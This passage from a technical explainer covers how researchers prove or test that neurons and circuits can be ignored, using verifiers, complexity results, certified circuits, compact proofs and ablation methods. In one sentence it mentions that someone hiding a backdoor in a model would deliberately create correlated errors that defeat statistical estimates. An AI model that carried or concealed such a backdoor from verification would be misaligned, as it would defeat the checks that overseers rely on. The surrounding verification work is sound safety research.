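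The solver rarely needs to find the exact maximum. Serra and colleagues point out that a negative upper bound is enough to prove a unit inactive, and that a solution with a positive value is enough to show that the unit can be active. The same method applies to a claim about the network's output if the analyst encodes the intact and altered networks side by side.

### Four kinds of redundant neuron

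Lahav and Katz use these tools to identify four kinds of redundancy. Each permits a different replacement, so each supports a different irrelevance claim.

A neuron is **phase-redundant** if it is stable, so replacing its ReLU with 0 or with the neuron's own input changes no value anywhere in the network. An analyst can therefore remove all phase-redundant neurons together, without the complications that affect neurons that are only removable. In the toy network, b, d and e are always 0, and a always equals x1. Removing all four leaves y = x1 + 10c, which is the original function.

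Units d and a are both removed, but for different reasons. Unit d contributes nothing to the output. The value of a still reaches the output because the smaller network connects x1 directly to the output, so only a's nonlinearity was irrelevant. Either removal gives an engineer a smaller network, but a researcher who takes "removed without loss" to mean "plays no part in the behavior" would be wrong about a.

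A neuron is **forward redundant** if it does switch, but replacing it changes only the next few layers before the effect cancels. To test for this, Lahav and Katz duplicate the part of the network after the neuron, replace the neuron in one copy, and have the verifier check whether the two copies can ever differ at a chosen later layer. Replacing unit a with 0 has this kind of effect, because b rises from 0 to x1 and the output stays the same. These removals change values inside the network, so the analyst has to retest the remaining neurons after each one. Lahav and Katz remove each neuron as soon as they prove it redundant, then continue with the smaller network.

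**Relaxed redundancy** accepts a small error. Instead of using 0 or the neuron's input, Lahav and Katz replace the ReLU with the straight line that has the smallest worst-case error over the neuron's range:

```
line:           ub·s / (ub − lb)  +  (−lb·ub) / (2(ub − lb))
largest error:  −lb·ub / (2(ub − lb))
```

The error is small when either bound is close to 0, so that the neuron is almost always on or almost always off. For a range of −1 to 1, the largest error is 0.25, and for a range of −0.1 to 1, it is about 0.045. Unit c has a range of −1.9 to 0.1, so its largest error is 0.19 / 4 = 0.0475. The output multiplies c by 10, so y changes by at most 0.475, compared with 1 if the analyst deletes c.

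Replacing c with the line gives a smaller worst-case error than deleting c, but a larger average error. If all inputs are equally likely, deleting c changes y by only about 0.0017 on average, because c is almost always 0, while the line changes y by about 0.17, because it is slightly wrong nearly everywhere. The line is therefore the better replacement under an every-input tolerance but about 100 times worse under a mean tolerance.

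When several neurons are replaced with lines, each replacement adds its own error to any error from earlier layers. A ReLU never enlarges a difference in its input, but a weight can, as the factor of 10 does here. Lahav and Katz carry the errors forward through the weights to bound the change in the final output.

**Result-preserving redundancy** applies to classifiers and requires only that the top-scoring label stay the same on every input. In one of Lahav and Katz's examples, removing a neuron changes two scores from 1.3 and 0.3 to 1.0 and 0.6, so the first label still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. This certificate is useful if the system acts on the label alone, but it guarantees nothing about a later step that uses the scores, such as a rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person.

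Proving that several neurons can be removed together is harder. Lahav and Katz first identified neurons that could each be removed without changing the network's result, used simulation to choose a large set of them, and then ran one verification query on the whole set. This succeeded in 75% of the regions they checked.

### How much can be removed from the collision-avoidance networks

Lahav and Katz report shrinking networks by up to 71% while keeping outputs within a tolerance of the original. They extend an earlier method by Gokulanathan and colleagues, which removed only "dead" neurons, those that are always off, and shrank networks by up to 10%.

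How much one can remove depends heavily on the input domain. Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Over the whole domain, Lahav and Katz could remove less than 5% of the neurons in the 45 networks. The shares below are cumulative from row to row, except that the last three rows are alternatives to one another:

| Neurons removed | Share of all neurons | Bound on the output error |
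|---|---|---|
| Always off | 4% | 0 |
| Also always on | 4.2% | 0 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.0001 each | 4.2% | 0.02 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.001 each | 4.6% | 2.64 |
| Also relaxed, error up to 0.01 each | 4.9% | 525.1 |

The outputs may change by much less than the bound of 525.1, since Lahav and Katz describe their error bounds as far from tight. But a bound that loose cannot show that the change stays within any reasonable tolerance, so the extra 0.7% of neurons is of little use.

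Dividing the domain produced much larger reductions. Lahav and Katz split the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gives 32,768 regions, and simplified a separate copy of the network for each. On average, 67.3% of the neurons were phase-redundant within a region. They ran the full procedure on 50 randomly chosen regions and removed 82.5% of the neurons. Another 7.2% were undecided because the verifier ran out of time.

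The result is a family of small networks that together replace the original. This suits a device that has plenty of storage but must respond quickly, since each input needs only one small network. It does not show that 82.5% of the neurons are irrelevant to the system, because each certificate holds only within its region, and a neuron that is unnecessary in one region may be essential in another.

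In their *Network Simplification* slides, Lahav and Katz say they do not expect the method to work well on image recognition networks. Halving the range of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image just once would produce 2^784 regions, or about 10^236.

### Finding every stable neuron with one optimization problem

The 2020 method of Serra and colleagues solved separate optimization problems for each neuron. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) replaced them with a single problem for the whole network. Its algorithm looks for inputs that rule out as many neurons as possible at once.

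1. Run the training data and list every neuron that never switched on and every neuron that never switched off.
2. Have the solver find an input that puts as many of the listed neurons as possible into the state not yet seen.
3. Remove those neurons from the list and repeat.
4. Stop when the solver proves that no input adds a new state. Every neuron still on the list is stable.

Suppose the sampled inputs for the toy network never switched on c, d or e. The solver finds an input that switches on c, such as (1, 1), so the algorithm takes c off the list. The solver then shows in a single proof that no input switches on d or e. A network with N neurons needs at most N + 1 rounds, and the algorithm can run all of them within one call to the solver. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, the algorithm was 183 times faster than the earlier method at the median.

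Serra and colleagues then delete the stably inactive neurons. They merge a stably active neuron into other stably active neurons when its weights are a linear combination of theirs, because its output is then a linear combination of their outputs plus a constant. If every neuron in a layer is stable, they fold the layer into the next one.

How much this method can remove depends on the network's training. Ordinary training left almost nothing to remove, so Serra and colleagues added ℓ1 regularization, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and makes more neurons stable. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections from sufficiently large regularized networks that were as accurate as unregularized ones.

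On CIFAR-10, 31% of the neurons and 56% of the connections were removed from networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. These networks, trained with a regularization penalty, averaged 53.6% accuracy, compared with 54.3% without the penalty. In networks with five such layers, the same penalty made 12.9% of the neurons removable, and accuracy was 54%, compared with 53% without it.

The proofs also show that the size of a weight is a poor indicator of its importance. Magnitude pruning, one of the most common heuristics, deletes the connections with the smallest weights first. At the same pruning ratio, it would have kept on average 18% of the connections that the exact method removed. Some of these had weights so large that magnitude pruning would have removed them only after deleting about 99% of the network.

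### Neurons that never switched on the training data

The exact step takes most of the time, so an engineer might skip it and treat every neuron that never changed state on the training data as stable. When Serra and colleagues tried this, they marked 31.93% of the neurons in MNIST classifiers as stable, and 40.86% in CIFAR-10 classifiers. On test images, 1.16% of the marked neurons for MNIST and 0.60% for CIFAR-10 did change state.

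Those rates are low enough that the shortcut may be reasonable for compressing an image classifier. In a small convolutional network, removing the extra neurons had no net effect on accuracy over a range of regularization strengths. But the test images come from the same source as the training images, and the rates count only the neurons that those test images switched. The share that some input in the whole domain would switch is at least as high, and accuracy on typical images doesn't show what happens on the inputs that switch them.

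The exact method has the opposite problem, because it will keep a neuron that switches only on images that look like static. Its domain for MNIST is every way of assigning 784 pixels a value between 0 and 1, and nearly all of these images look like static. Serra and colleagues tried a narrower domain, in which the pixel values must add up to between 15 and 320, the range they had observed in the data. Among the runs that finished both with and without this restriction, it shortened 69.6% and cut the typical running time by 17.7%. An analyst can exclude implausible inputs this way only if something in the deployed system keeps them out.

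### Why proof costs more than refutation

Refuting a neuron's stability takes two inputs, but proving it requires an argument that covers every input. The running times reported by Serra and colleagues reflect this difference. For MNIST networks with two layers of 800 neurons and no regularization, the algorithm took about 38 seconds to find that no neuron was removable. With a regularization strength that made 12% of the neurons removable, it took about 1,300 seconds on average. Depth also increased the running time, and with five layers of 100 neurons and strong regularization, three of five runs hit the three-hour limit.

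*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) shows that much of this difficulty is inherent. It studies multi-layer perceptrons, networks of fully connected layers like the ones above. Checking the effect of one removal on one input is easy, since it takes two runs of the network. It becomes hard when the claim covers many possible removals or all inputs.

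Adolfi and colleagues prove that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a model's output on a single input survives the removal of any k neurons from a set H. If the output does not survive, a set of k or fewer neurons whose removal changes it is a short proof. If it does survive, there is in general no short proof unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt. Deciding this for all inputs is at least as hard. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input is NP-complete, and under standard assumptions it cannot be approximated efficiently either.

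The problem remains difficult even for shallow networks, but keeping H small helps. For a single input, the computation required then grows steeply only with the size of H, because one can try every subset. Adolfi and colleagues extend this result to all inputs when the network also has few input units. This is consistent with the experiments, in which Lahav and Katz's method worked on five inputs but seemed unlikely to work on images. Proofs about whole circuits, covered in the next section, require a harder search because they involve many components at once.

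Adolfi and colleagues also prove that several of these problems are W[1]-hard. This means that, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, no algorithm can solve them in a time that grows steeply only with a small quantity such as depth.

These are all worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier. Serra and colleagues make the same point about mixed-integer programs, which are hard in theory, though modern solvers often handle large ones.

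### What verifiers can handle

In their 2021 experiments, Serra and colleagues used fully connected networks with up to 1,600 hidden neurons, and they state that their approach does not apply to very large networks. For the convolutional network, they used the training-data shortcut instead of the solver, so they had no proof for those removals.

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the domain is a small neighborhood of one input, such as a photograph with every pixel free to change slightly. Most ReLUs then stay in one state, as they did in the small regions of Lahav and Katz, so the verifier has few cases to split. The resulting certificate covers only that photograph and its near copies, so it does not prove that a neuron is irrelevant to all photographs.

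Transformers add further obstacles. Attention multiplies computed values together and applies a softmax, and neither operation is piecewise linear, so the encoding above does not cover them. To cover all possible inputs, an analyst can enclose the vectors for every word in the vocabulary in one box and propagate bounds from there. These bounds are sound, but they can be loose because they must hold for every point in the box, and most of those points correspond to no word.

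Recent work on larger models mostly offers evidence weaker than proof. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, call full equivalence between a network and its decomposed version unnecessarily strong and "typically infeasible to establish". They test convolutional networks, language transformers and vision transformers by searching for counterexamples near the decision boundary, where a small change to the input flips the predicted class. Decomposition largely preserved the decisions of the language models, but often not those of the vision models.

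The two findings differ in strength. A changed decision in a vision model is a counterexample that anyone can check by running both versions of the model. For the language models, Lee and colleagues have evidence from a targeted search, which is better than a random sample but doesn't cover the inputs the search did not reach.

### Real numbers and floating point

A proof about exact real numbers can also fail to hold for the software that runs the network, because computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation can be off by about 6 parts in 100 million. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 8 and 16 are spaced 0.0625 apart. A certificate that a logit near 10 changes by at most 0.01 therefore means little for such a model, because the smallest nonzero change the logit can make is larger than 0.01.

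Rounding affects some removals more than others. Deleting a neuron that always outputs exactly 0 removes a zero from a sum, which can't change the result unless the hardware then adds the remaining terms in a different order. Merging stably active neurons replaces the original weights with new ones, so the two networks' outputs can differ in the last digits even though they are equal in exact arithmetic. This difference can change a classifier's predicted label only when the scores of two labels are almost tied.

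Mixed-integer solvers also round, usually treating a value within a small tolerance of a whole number as whole. If the tolerance is 0.00001 and M is 10,000, the solver can accept z = 0.00001 as "off" while the constraint r ≤ M·z still lets the neuron output 0.1. Running the network on a false counterexample can expose it, but a false proof is harder to detect because the certificate is only as reliable as the solver that produced it.

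A practical safeguard is to require a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. For unit e, the first linear bound was exactly 0 and the exact bound was −0.5. Both prove the claim for real numbers, but only the exact bound leaves ample room for rounding error, so it is worth the extra computation.

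## Proving that everything outside a circuit can be ignored

Proving a circuit means showing that everything outside it can be replaced at the same time, which proofs about single components don't establish. In the toy network, if {a, c} is a circuit, then b, d and e can be replaced together. Hadad and colleagues use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove such claims for small image networks, and they work out when a proven circuit is as small as it could be.

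### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

Let C be the circuit and f_G the intact model. Write f_C(z | α) for the output on input z when the components in C run as usual and all the others are held at the values α. A circuit is input-robust if one fixed choice of α, such as all zeros, works for every input in the domain Z:

```
‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ      for all z in Z
```

Here δ is the tolerance. In practice, Z consists of all inputs within a small distance ε of at least one example x_j.

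A circuit is patching-robust if the input can stay at any of the examples while the values outside the circuit vary:

```
‖f_C(x_j | α) − f_G(x_j)‖ ≤ δ      for all α in H(Z) and every example x_j
```

H(Z) contains every combination of values that the outside components take together when the intact model runs on some input in Z. The condition therefore covers activation patching from every input in Z, including the infinitely many that no one tests.

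The two tests can disagree. Let Z be all inputs to the toy network. With zeros outside the circuit, {b, c} is input-robust, because b supplies x1 when a outputs 0. It is not patching-robust, because if x1 is 0 and a receives the value 1 from another input, the output is 1 instead of 0. The circuit {a, c} passes both tests, since b, d and e are 0 on every input in the unmodified network.

### Putting model and circuit in one query

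For input robustness, Hadad and colleagues use the side-by-side comparison described earlier. The full model and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, and the copy's missing components stay fixed at α.

For patching robustness, the copy gets the example x_j and the full model gets any z in Z, while extra connections carry the values of the components outside the circuit from the model into the copy. A combined test needs three networks, one to supply the patched values, one to give the correct output, and one to run the circuit.

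### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The full model always passes these tests, so a certificate is informative only if the circuit is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a network of six components that are combined by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

```
v1 = x2      v2 = v3 = x1      v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2      v6 = 0
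output = v1 XOR v2 XOR v3 XOR v4 XOR v5 XOR v6 = x2
```

The output is x2 because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5. A removed component contributes 0, and a circuit is faithful if it outputs x2 on all four inputs.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the components breaks it | All six: v6 can go, but v1 can't |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | {v1, v2, v3} |
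| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | {v2, v4} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | {v1} |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is not subset-minimal, because removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which is enough. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit is {v1, …, v5}, but removing any one of those five breaks it, so it is locally minimal too.)

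The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal even though it omits v1, which can produce the behavior on its own. Certifying a circuit therefore proves that the components outside it can be replaced together, but not that they are strictly irrelevant, since some of them may belong to another circuit that works equally well.

The basic search is greedy. It starts with the full model, visits each component once, usually from the last layer to the first, and removes the component if the verifier can certify the circuit that remains. On the toy network, with everything outside the circuit set to zero, this order leaves {a, c}, while the opposite order starts by removing a and leaves {b, c}.

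One pass over n components takes n queries. Repeating the passes until no single removal succeeds gives a locally minimal circuit and can take on the order of n² queries. A binary search takes about log n queries but guarantees only quasi-minimality.

### When adding a component cannot break the circuit

If the test is monotone, so that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, a single greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit. The algorithm keeps a component only if the current circuit fails the test without it, and every subset of that circuit that lacks the component then also fails.

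Hadad and colleagues prove that the combined test is monotone under two conditions. The patched values must come from a domain Z′ that includes Z, and the reachable values must be "closed under concatenation". The second condition means that if some components take certain values on one input in Z′, and others take certain values on another, then a single input in Z′ produces both sets of values.

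Closure is a very demanding condition. If a unit reads only from other components, their values determine its value. Closure requires each combination of their values to be possible alongside every value the unit ever takes, so the unit must be constant. An ordinary layered network, like those in the paper's experiments, therefore meets the condition only if nothing after the first layer varies over Z′.

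The test can be monotone even when closure fails. In the toy network, the circuits that pass the combined test are exactly those that contain both a and c, so adding a component never makes a passing circuit fail. Closure fails because a is never 0 when c is 0.1.

An analyst who needs a guarantee can use interval bound propagation to compute an interval for each component outside the circuit, then let each one take any value in its interval, independently of the others. Any value a component computes inside the circuit also lies in its interval, so returning a component to the circuit can only narrow the possible outputs. The drawback is that the test is stricter. For the toy network, the interval bounds let b reach 1 and e reach 1.5, so both have to stay and only d can be left out, the same result that causal irrelevance gave.

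### Finding the smallest circuit from the sets that break it

Even a subset-minimal circuit may be larger than necessary, and trying every circuit is impractical. Hadad and colleagues instead look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest blocking sets correspond to contrastive explanations in formal explainability.

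As with those explanations, a circuit is faithful under a monotone test exactly when it shares a component with every blocking set. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore a minimum hitting set, the smallest set that meets this condition. The algorithm tests the removal of single components, then pairs, then triples, and records the groups whose removal breaks the model as blocking sets. A solver computes a minimum hitting set for the recorded groups, and the verifier checks whether it is faithful. If so, it is the smallest possible circuit. Otherwise, its size is still a lower bound, because the list is missing some blocking sets and adding them cannot make the minimum hitting set smaller.

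This took thousands of queries per image for an MNIST network with only 34 neurons, though the queries can run in parallel. No certified circuit was smaller than the bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. The bound depends on monotonicity. The closure theorem doesn't establish monotonicity for this network, but the results are consistent with it.

### How sampled circuits compared with certified ones

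Hadad and colleagues ran the greedy search on networks for four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs), and TaxiNet (runway images for steering a taxiing aircraft). For each circuit, they picked three images and replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros. One version of the search tested only those three images, while the other required a proof for every image in the neighborhoods of those three.

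| Dataset | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

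All of the certified circuits were necessarily robust, because the search removed a component only after proving that the circuit would stay robust without it. The experiment showed that this robustness required few extra components, between 0.7 and 3.3 on average. Three images are a weak test, and a search that also tried thousands of perturbed copies would probably have caught some of the failures.

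The certificates behind the "100% robust" result each cover only three images and their near copies. The tolerance was 2 logits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for GTSRB. It applied only to the logit of the correct class, so a certified circuit could still choose a different class. When the test instead required the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled MNIST circuits passed. They averaged 5.2 neurons, compared with 12.0 for the certified circuits.

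Far fewer neurons could be ignored when the neighborhood was larger. At a radius of 0.05 instead of 0.01, none of the sampled MNIST circuits was robust, and the certified circuits kept an average of 28.8 of the 34 neurons.

The patching experiments compared circuits found with zeros or averages outside the circuit to circuits certified for a whole range of patched values:

| Dataset | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with averages | Size with zeros / averages / certificate |
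|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 |

Every certified circuit was again robust, but each took up to 90 minutes. The percentages exclude cases in which the verifier ran out of time, which made up 31% of the total for CIFAR-10.

These patching certificates are little evidence that the rest of the network can be deleted. The patched values came from slightly altered versions of the circuit's own input image, so they still carried nearly all the information about that image. At a radius of 0, even an empty circuit would pass, because every component would receive its original value. Consistent with this, certified MNIST circuits averaged 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. Someone who wants to delete the rest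 of the network needs the input-robust certificate, or a patching domain that includes very different images.

### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

A verifier makes almost no use of what researchers know about how a network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use this knowledge to write shorter proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They aimed to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

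Running the model on every sequence proves the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. The shorter proofs rely on an explanation of the mechanism. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changed the average accuracy only from 99.92% to 99.93%.

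That ablation suggests that the position-dependent part is irrelevant, but we can't assume this in a proof. Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which sets the parts outside the explanation to whatever values would do the most damage. If the model would still answer correctly, the unexplained parts can't change the answer. If it might not, they count the answer as wrong, even though the real model may get it right. The bound therefore remains true even when a bad explanation lowers it.

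| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also treat sufficiently small numbers as a group | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of shared terms | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It works because, if these transformers give correct answers on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, they also give correct answers on all other sequences.

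The last two rows differ in how they handle two terms that depend on the same number. Suppose the terms are 10y and −10y + z, where y and z can each be 0 or 1. Their sum is z, which is never below 0. Minimizing them separately gives 0 and −10, which add up to −10, because y is 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. Gross and colleagues avoid this by moving the part that depends only on y into the first term, which gives the true minimum of 0 in this example. This requires knowing which variables each term depends on.

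An explanation that fits the model better gives a tighter bound at the same proof length. Compact proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, consider them promising for that reason. They point to two earlier analyses of networks trained on the same algorithmic task, whose explanations both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Wilson Wu and others applied compact proofs to such networks in 2025. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

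A compact proof of accuracy supports a claim about the average over inputs rather than about every input. If the true accuracy is 99.9% and the proven bound is 95%, the unexplained parts account for at most 4.9 percentage points of accuracy, but they could still decide the answer on a few sequences.

### Why small errors make the bound useless

An explanation usually leaves a small error in every part of a network. In the real model these errors tend to cancel, but a worst-case bound must allow for all of them adding up unless we can prove that they don't. If 10,000 independent errors each have size 0.01 and a random sign, the size of their sum is typically about 1, but the worst case is 100.

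Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single attention head. The matrix that sets the attention scores is almost entirely explained by one direction, about 620 times as strong as the next. But that matrix is a product of several others. When they simplified each factor separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

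Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* gives the recursion for a proof that goes through the network layer by layer:

```
error bound after layer l  =  K_l × (error bound after layer l − 1)  +  new error in layer l
```

K_l is the largest factor by which layer l can enlarge a difference in its input. If K_l is 2 for every layer and each layer adds a difference of 0.01, the bound on the total difference after 12 layers is about 41.

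The paper derives this recursion for crosscoders, which describe the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. With a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, researchers would not need to write each proof by hand. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the bound was informative within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that interact within a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid such interactions raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% and increased the reconstruction error by 20%.

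### Bringing verification to language models

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that certified circuits and compact proofs remain limited to small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to extend as verifiers improve. Two other 2026 papers show what can already be done at the scale of GPT-2 and what has to be given up.

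Interpretability researchers often replace part of a language model with a network whose features are easier to read, then study those features. This treats whatever the replacement fails to reproduce as irrelevant. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use a verifier to bound the difference between the original and the replacement, one layer at a time, for a sentence and its paraphrases.

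For GPT-2, the differences were substantial and grew in later layers. Deliberately chosen inputs also produced larger differences there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Training a replacement to reduce the verifier's bound cut the certified difference by about 90% in one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the sentence changed. GPT-2's own sensitivity to wording may be part of the reason, since it changed its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases that replaced a single word with a synonym.

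These certificates don't yet combine into one for the whole model. Ladner and Althoff would need to show that everything a layer can output lies within the set of inputs verified for the next layer. They currently build each set from sampled activations, and the set for one GPT-2 layer was about five times too small. A paraphrase could therefore produce activations that no certificate covers.

The alternative is to change the model until a proof becomes feasible. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) built a model the size of GPT-2 small with piecewise-linear attention weights and activations and no normalization layers, then replaced an attention head with a short symbolic program. The resulting circuit has three connections and decides whether to close a quotation with a single or a double quote. A solver proved in about 67 seconds that the circuit agrees with a reference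 program on 1,280 prompts, and that small changes to its final internal values never alter the decision.

Somani stresses that the certificate applies to the rebuilt circuit and those prompts, not to an ordinary language model. But on a closely related task, choosing the right closing bracket, the circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 attention heads, so no head could be ignored.

### Heuristic and statistical arguments

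Gross and colleagues suggest a different way to handle accumulating errors, which is to consider the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made this its main approach. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the aim as verifying that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations, using a mathematical kind of explanation. This kind of explanation, called a heuristic argument, assumes that unexplained quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Under that assumption, the 10,000 errors would typically sum to about 1, instead of the worst case of 100.

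*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) shows that such estimates can be accurate. The method starts with the input distribution and calculates the approximate means, covariances and higher-order statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. On networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units, it was about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling.

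The advantage was especially large for rare events, which matter most for catching a false claim of irrelevance. A set of 5,695 samples will almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million event. With a similar amount of computation, the method estimated probabilities about 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, typically with an error under 30%.

These results hold on average over networks with random weights. Wu and colleagues say that the problem remains open for trained networks and for networks chosen by an adversary, and that solving it in those cases will probably require information about how the weights were produced. Training selects weights for what they do together, so the errors in a trained network may be correlated in ways that errors in a random network would not be, and someone hiding a backdoor in a model would create such correlations deliberately.

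Statistical tests avoid assumptions about the weights. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) lists both region-wide certification of circuits and tests of a circuit's fidelity that stay valid whenever the analyst stops sampling. If 3,000 inputs drawn at random from a distribution produce no failure, the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This result supports only a claim about the fraction of inputs from that distribution that pass.

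A sound analysis is safe to act on because it can err in only one direction. Replacing worst-case proof with a heuristic estimate loses this safety, since the estimate can be wrong in either direction and a later argument can overturn it.

For large models, worst-case methods currently give mostly vacuous bounds, which don't justify removing anything. Whether to use an estimate or a worst-case proof depends on what could go wrong. If the inputs come from a known distribution and a rare failure is tolerable, a good estimate is more useful than a bound of 0%. If someone may search for an input that causes a failure, an average over inputs is not enough, because only a worst-case proof rules the failure out.

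## Testing irrelevance by ablation and patching

When a model is too large to verify, the usual way to test an irrelevance claim is to replace the component, run the model on some prompts and see whether the behavior changes. The result depends heavily on the method. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along one connection, what value to insert, at which token positions, whether to damage a working run or repair a damaged one, and whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the published circuit studies it compares make all six choices the same way.

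Many of the experiments below use indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt names two people and then repeats one name, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes it with the other name, "John". Kevin Wang and others published a circuit of attention heads for this task in 2022, so researchers can check whether a test finds heads already known to matter.

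### What to put in the component's place

Besides zero and mean ablation, testers use two methods that replace a component's value with its value on another prompt. Resample ablation uses a random prompt, while counterfactual ablation uses one that matches the original except in the detail under study, such as the names.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways a replacement can do harm, called deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needed, and only this kind of harm shows that the model needed the component. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the model treats the input as a different one or receives a contradictory mixture absent from its training.

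Unit a in the toy network illustrates the difference. If all inputs between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the average change in y is:

| Replacement for a | Average change in y |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean (0.5) | 0.125 |
| Value from a random other input | 0.19 |

All three replacements remove all the information that unit a carries about the input. Unit b can compensate for a value that is missing or too low, but not for one that is too high, so the changes in the last two rows come entirely from spoofing. With random values, the excess adds about 0.17 on average, and unit e, which switches on when the excess is above 0.5, adds the other 0.02.

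Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component with whatever constant does the least harm:

```
a* = the constant a that minimizes  E[ L( f_a(x), f(x) ) ]    for x ~ D
```

Here f is the intact model, f_a is the model with the component held at a, and L is a loss that measures how far apart their outputs are. For unit a, the best constant is 0. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement picks a constant at random, so its average loss is an average of those constants' losses and can't be lower than the smallest of them.

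In practice, one finds a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 steps and ends early if the validation loss stops improving.

On IOI, the loss from optimal ablation for the median attention head or MLP was 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss from resampling, and 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from spoofing. Component rankings from optimal ablation also had a rank correlation of 0.907 with those from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

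Optimal ablation is therefore the most lenient of these tests for showing irrelevance. If zero, mean or resample ablation causes almost no loss, optimal ablation must also cause almost none on the same prompts, but the reverse doesn't hold. A null result under optimal ablation supports replacing the component with the constant a* in the pruned model, but not deleting it and leaving zeros.

### When the replacement is too close to the original

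A test can also find no effect because it hardly changed the component. In the toy network, unit c is 0 on 99.5% of inputs. If a tester replaces c with its value from another random input, both values are 0 about 99% of the time, so nearly every trial leaves the network unchanged.

With language models, the second prompt determines what the test can detect, as in the Colosseum example. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter an IOI sentence that begins with "John and Mary" and repeats "John". Changing "Mary" to "Alice" affects components that represent the names. It has little effect on a head that detects repeated names, because "John" still occurs twice. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repetition, so the patch changes that head's output.

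Counterfactual ablation is especially likely to leave a component's value nearly unchanged because the two prompts share most of their words. Li and Janson note that the replacement value still depends on the original prompt, so it may pass on information that the model can use. A tester can check for this by recording how much each patch changed the component's value. If the value barely changed, the test provides almost no evidence about the component.

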